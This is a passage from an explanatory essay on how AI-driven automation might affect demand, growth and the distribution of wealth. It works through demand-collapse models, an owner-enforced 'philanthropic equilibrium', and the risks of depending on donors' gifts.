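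The basic model probably exaggerates the damage, because it assumes that owners buy none of the goods. Any profits they spent on those goods would replace some of the lost demand. In an illustration by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, automating a $100 job saves $70 and costs firms $35 in sales. If owners spent half of that $70 on the same goods, they would make up the whole loss. The basic model also assumes that firms produce as much as before and cut prices until everything sells, so the owners' dollars buy more. The model describes a danger that might arise if many people lost their jobs quickly, and its inventors don't claim that this has happened.

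In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas considers whether the whole economy could shrink because people without wages stopped buying things. Imas starts with an island where 100 workers and ten owners live on fish and coconuts. Machines take over all the work and could produce 10,000 fish and coconuts a day. But the workers have no money to buy any, and each owner wants only ten of each, so the machines make 200 and stand idle the rest of the time.

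Imas then puts numbers on the idea. Output depends on how much people would spend whatever their income, and on how much of each extra dollar they spend:

output = basic spending ÷ (1 − share of each extra dollar that people spend).

In a hypothetical economy, workers at first receive 60 percent of income and spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, while owners receive the rest and spend 20 cents. On average, people spend 62 cents of each extra dollar and save 38 cents. If basic spending, which doesn't depend on income, is $38, output is 38 ÷ 0.38, or $100. If workers' share of income falls to 5 percent, average spending falls to 23.5 cents of each extra dollar, and saving rises to 76.5 cents. Cheaper goods raise basic spending only to $40, so output falls to 40 ÷ 0.765, or about $52, although the machines could produce much more.

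In this slump, giving money to workers would cost the owners little as a group. If they gave another dollar, workers would spend most of it, output would rise by about 92 cents, and the owners would receive 87 cents of that, so they would still lose 13 cents. An owner who gave alone would lose more, because most of the 87 cents would go to other owners.

Imas doubts that such a slump would happen. Workers' share of income would have to fall very far, and owners would have to run out of things to want, although people have kept inventing new ones, from air conditioning to video games. Governments would probably step in before the economy began to shrink. Imas told Patel that owners would also have to leave their savings idle, which seems especially unlikely when they could build more data centres and robots. Philip Trammell told Imas that these conditions were very implausible.

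Those are good reasons to expect the economy to keep growing, but they also support the point of Carvalho's car factory example, that owners could prosper without ordinary customers. Even on Imas's island, where output collapses, the ten owners still have all the fish and coconuts they want, while the 100 workers go hungry.

### An agreement that owners enforce on one another

Trammell and Ho describe a "philanthropic equilibrium" in which owners keep giving because other owners expect them to. For example, 100 owners might each earn $5 million a year by trading with one another, give $1 million a year to people without an income, and refuse to trade with any owner who doesn't give. Each owner is better off giving $1 million than losing $5 million, so the gifts could continue indefinitely without any law requiring them.

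Trammell and Ho see two ways this arrangement could break down. First, a shock could change what the owners expect of one another. If several missed their payments during a crisis and nobody punished them, the rest would learn that they could stop too. Second, the owners could renegotiate, and the people who live on the gifts would have no say. If all 100 owners agreed to keep trading but stop giving, each would save $1 million a year and lose nothing.

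Better robots could weaken the arrangement further. If an owner's machines could make nearly everything the owner wanted, trading with the others might be worth only $500,000 a year, and the owner would then lose less by being shut out than by giving.

### Owners who never have enough

Some rich people behave as if they always have a use for more money, whereas the case for giving assumes that they eventually have little use for it. Patel pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg could have Meta pay out its profits for him to spend, but he prefers that it build more data centres.

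Imas replied that few people want wealth purely for its own sake. They usually want to be admired, which is one reason the great industrialists built libraries. Patel thought they built them because they were going to die. Their children often managed the money badly or spent it, so even a family that cared only about getting richer did not come to own everything. Much longer lives, or trusts that kept investing as their founders wished, could remove that limit.

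Trammell added that owners can have reasons other than greed to keep accumulating wealth. People who want to shape a society's politics or religion may need to outspend others who want to shape it differently. A philanthropist might even give nothing to hungry families today, saving everything to create as many happy beings as possible in the distant future.

Trammell expects people who never feel they have enough to end up with most of the wealth, like the thriftier family in the earlier example. This problem is serious if generous people give away a lot, but it develops very slowly if they give away only a little. Suppose 100 equally rich owners earn 10 percent a year, and all but one of them give away 1 percent of their wealth annually. The one who gives nothing would take about 500 years to own as much as the other 99 combined. If the others gave away 5 percent, it would take about a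 century. So if the owners' wealth grew large enough for 1 percent of it to support everyone, generous owners could pay for centuries before those who gave nothing became far richer than them.

### Living on gifts that can stop

Imas told Patel that he worries about people depending on a government cheque, because their basic needs would be at the mercy of whoever was in power. Depending on a donor would be worse in one respect, since recipients cannot vote a donor out. They might be afraid to criticise the donor's companies or politics. They would also find it hard to sign a long lease or plan for a child if the money could stop next year.

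Even a well-meaning donor can change their mind. In 2006, Warren Buffett pledged about 83 percent of his wealth to charity, most of it to the Gates Foundation, in yearly instalments. In 2024, he announced that the foundation would get nothing more after his death and that his children would distribute the rest through a new charitable trust. In June 2026, Fortune reported that he was breaking from his "lifetime" pledge to the foundation. He was free to choose other good causes, and the foundation has about $75 billion of its own to fall back on, but a family that relied on a donor for food would have no such reserve.

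An owner who wanted to give people security could hand over assets instead of promising yearly payments. Shares worth $210,000 that earned 4 percent a year above inflation would give the household in the earlier example its $8,400 every year, and the donor could not take them back. But the donor would have to give up 25 times the yearly payment at the start, so perhaps few of the people who would gladly promise $8,400 a year would do it.
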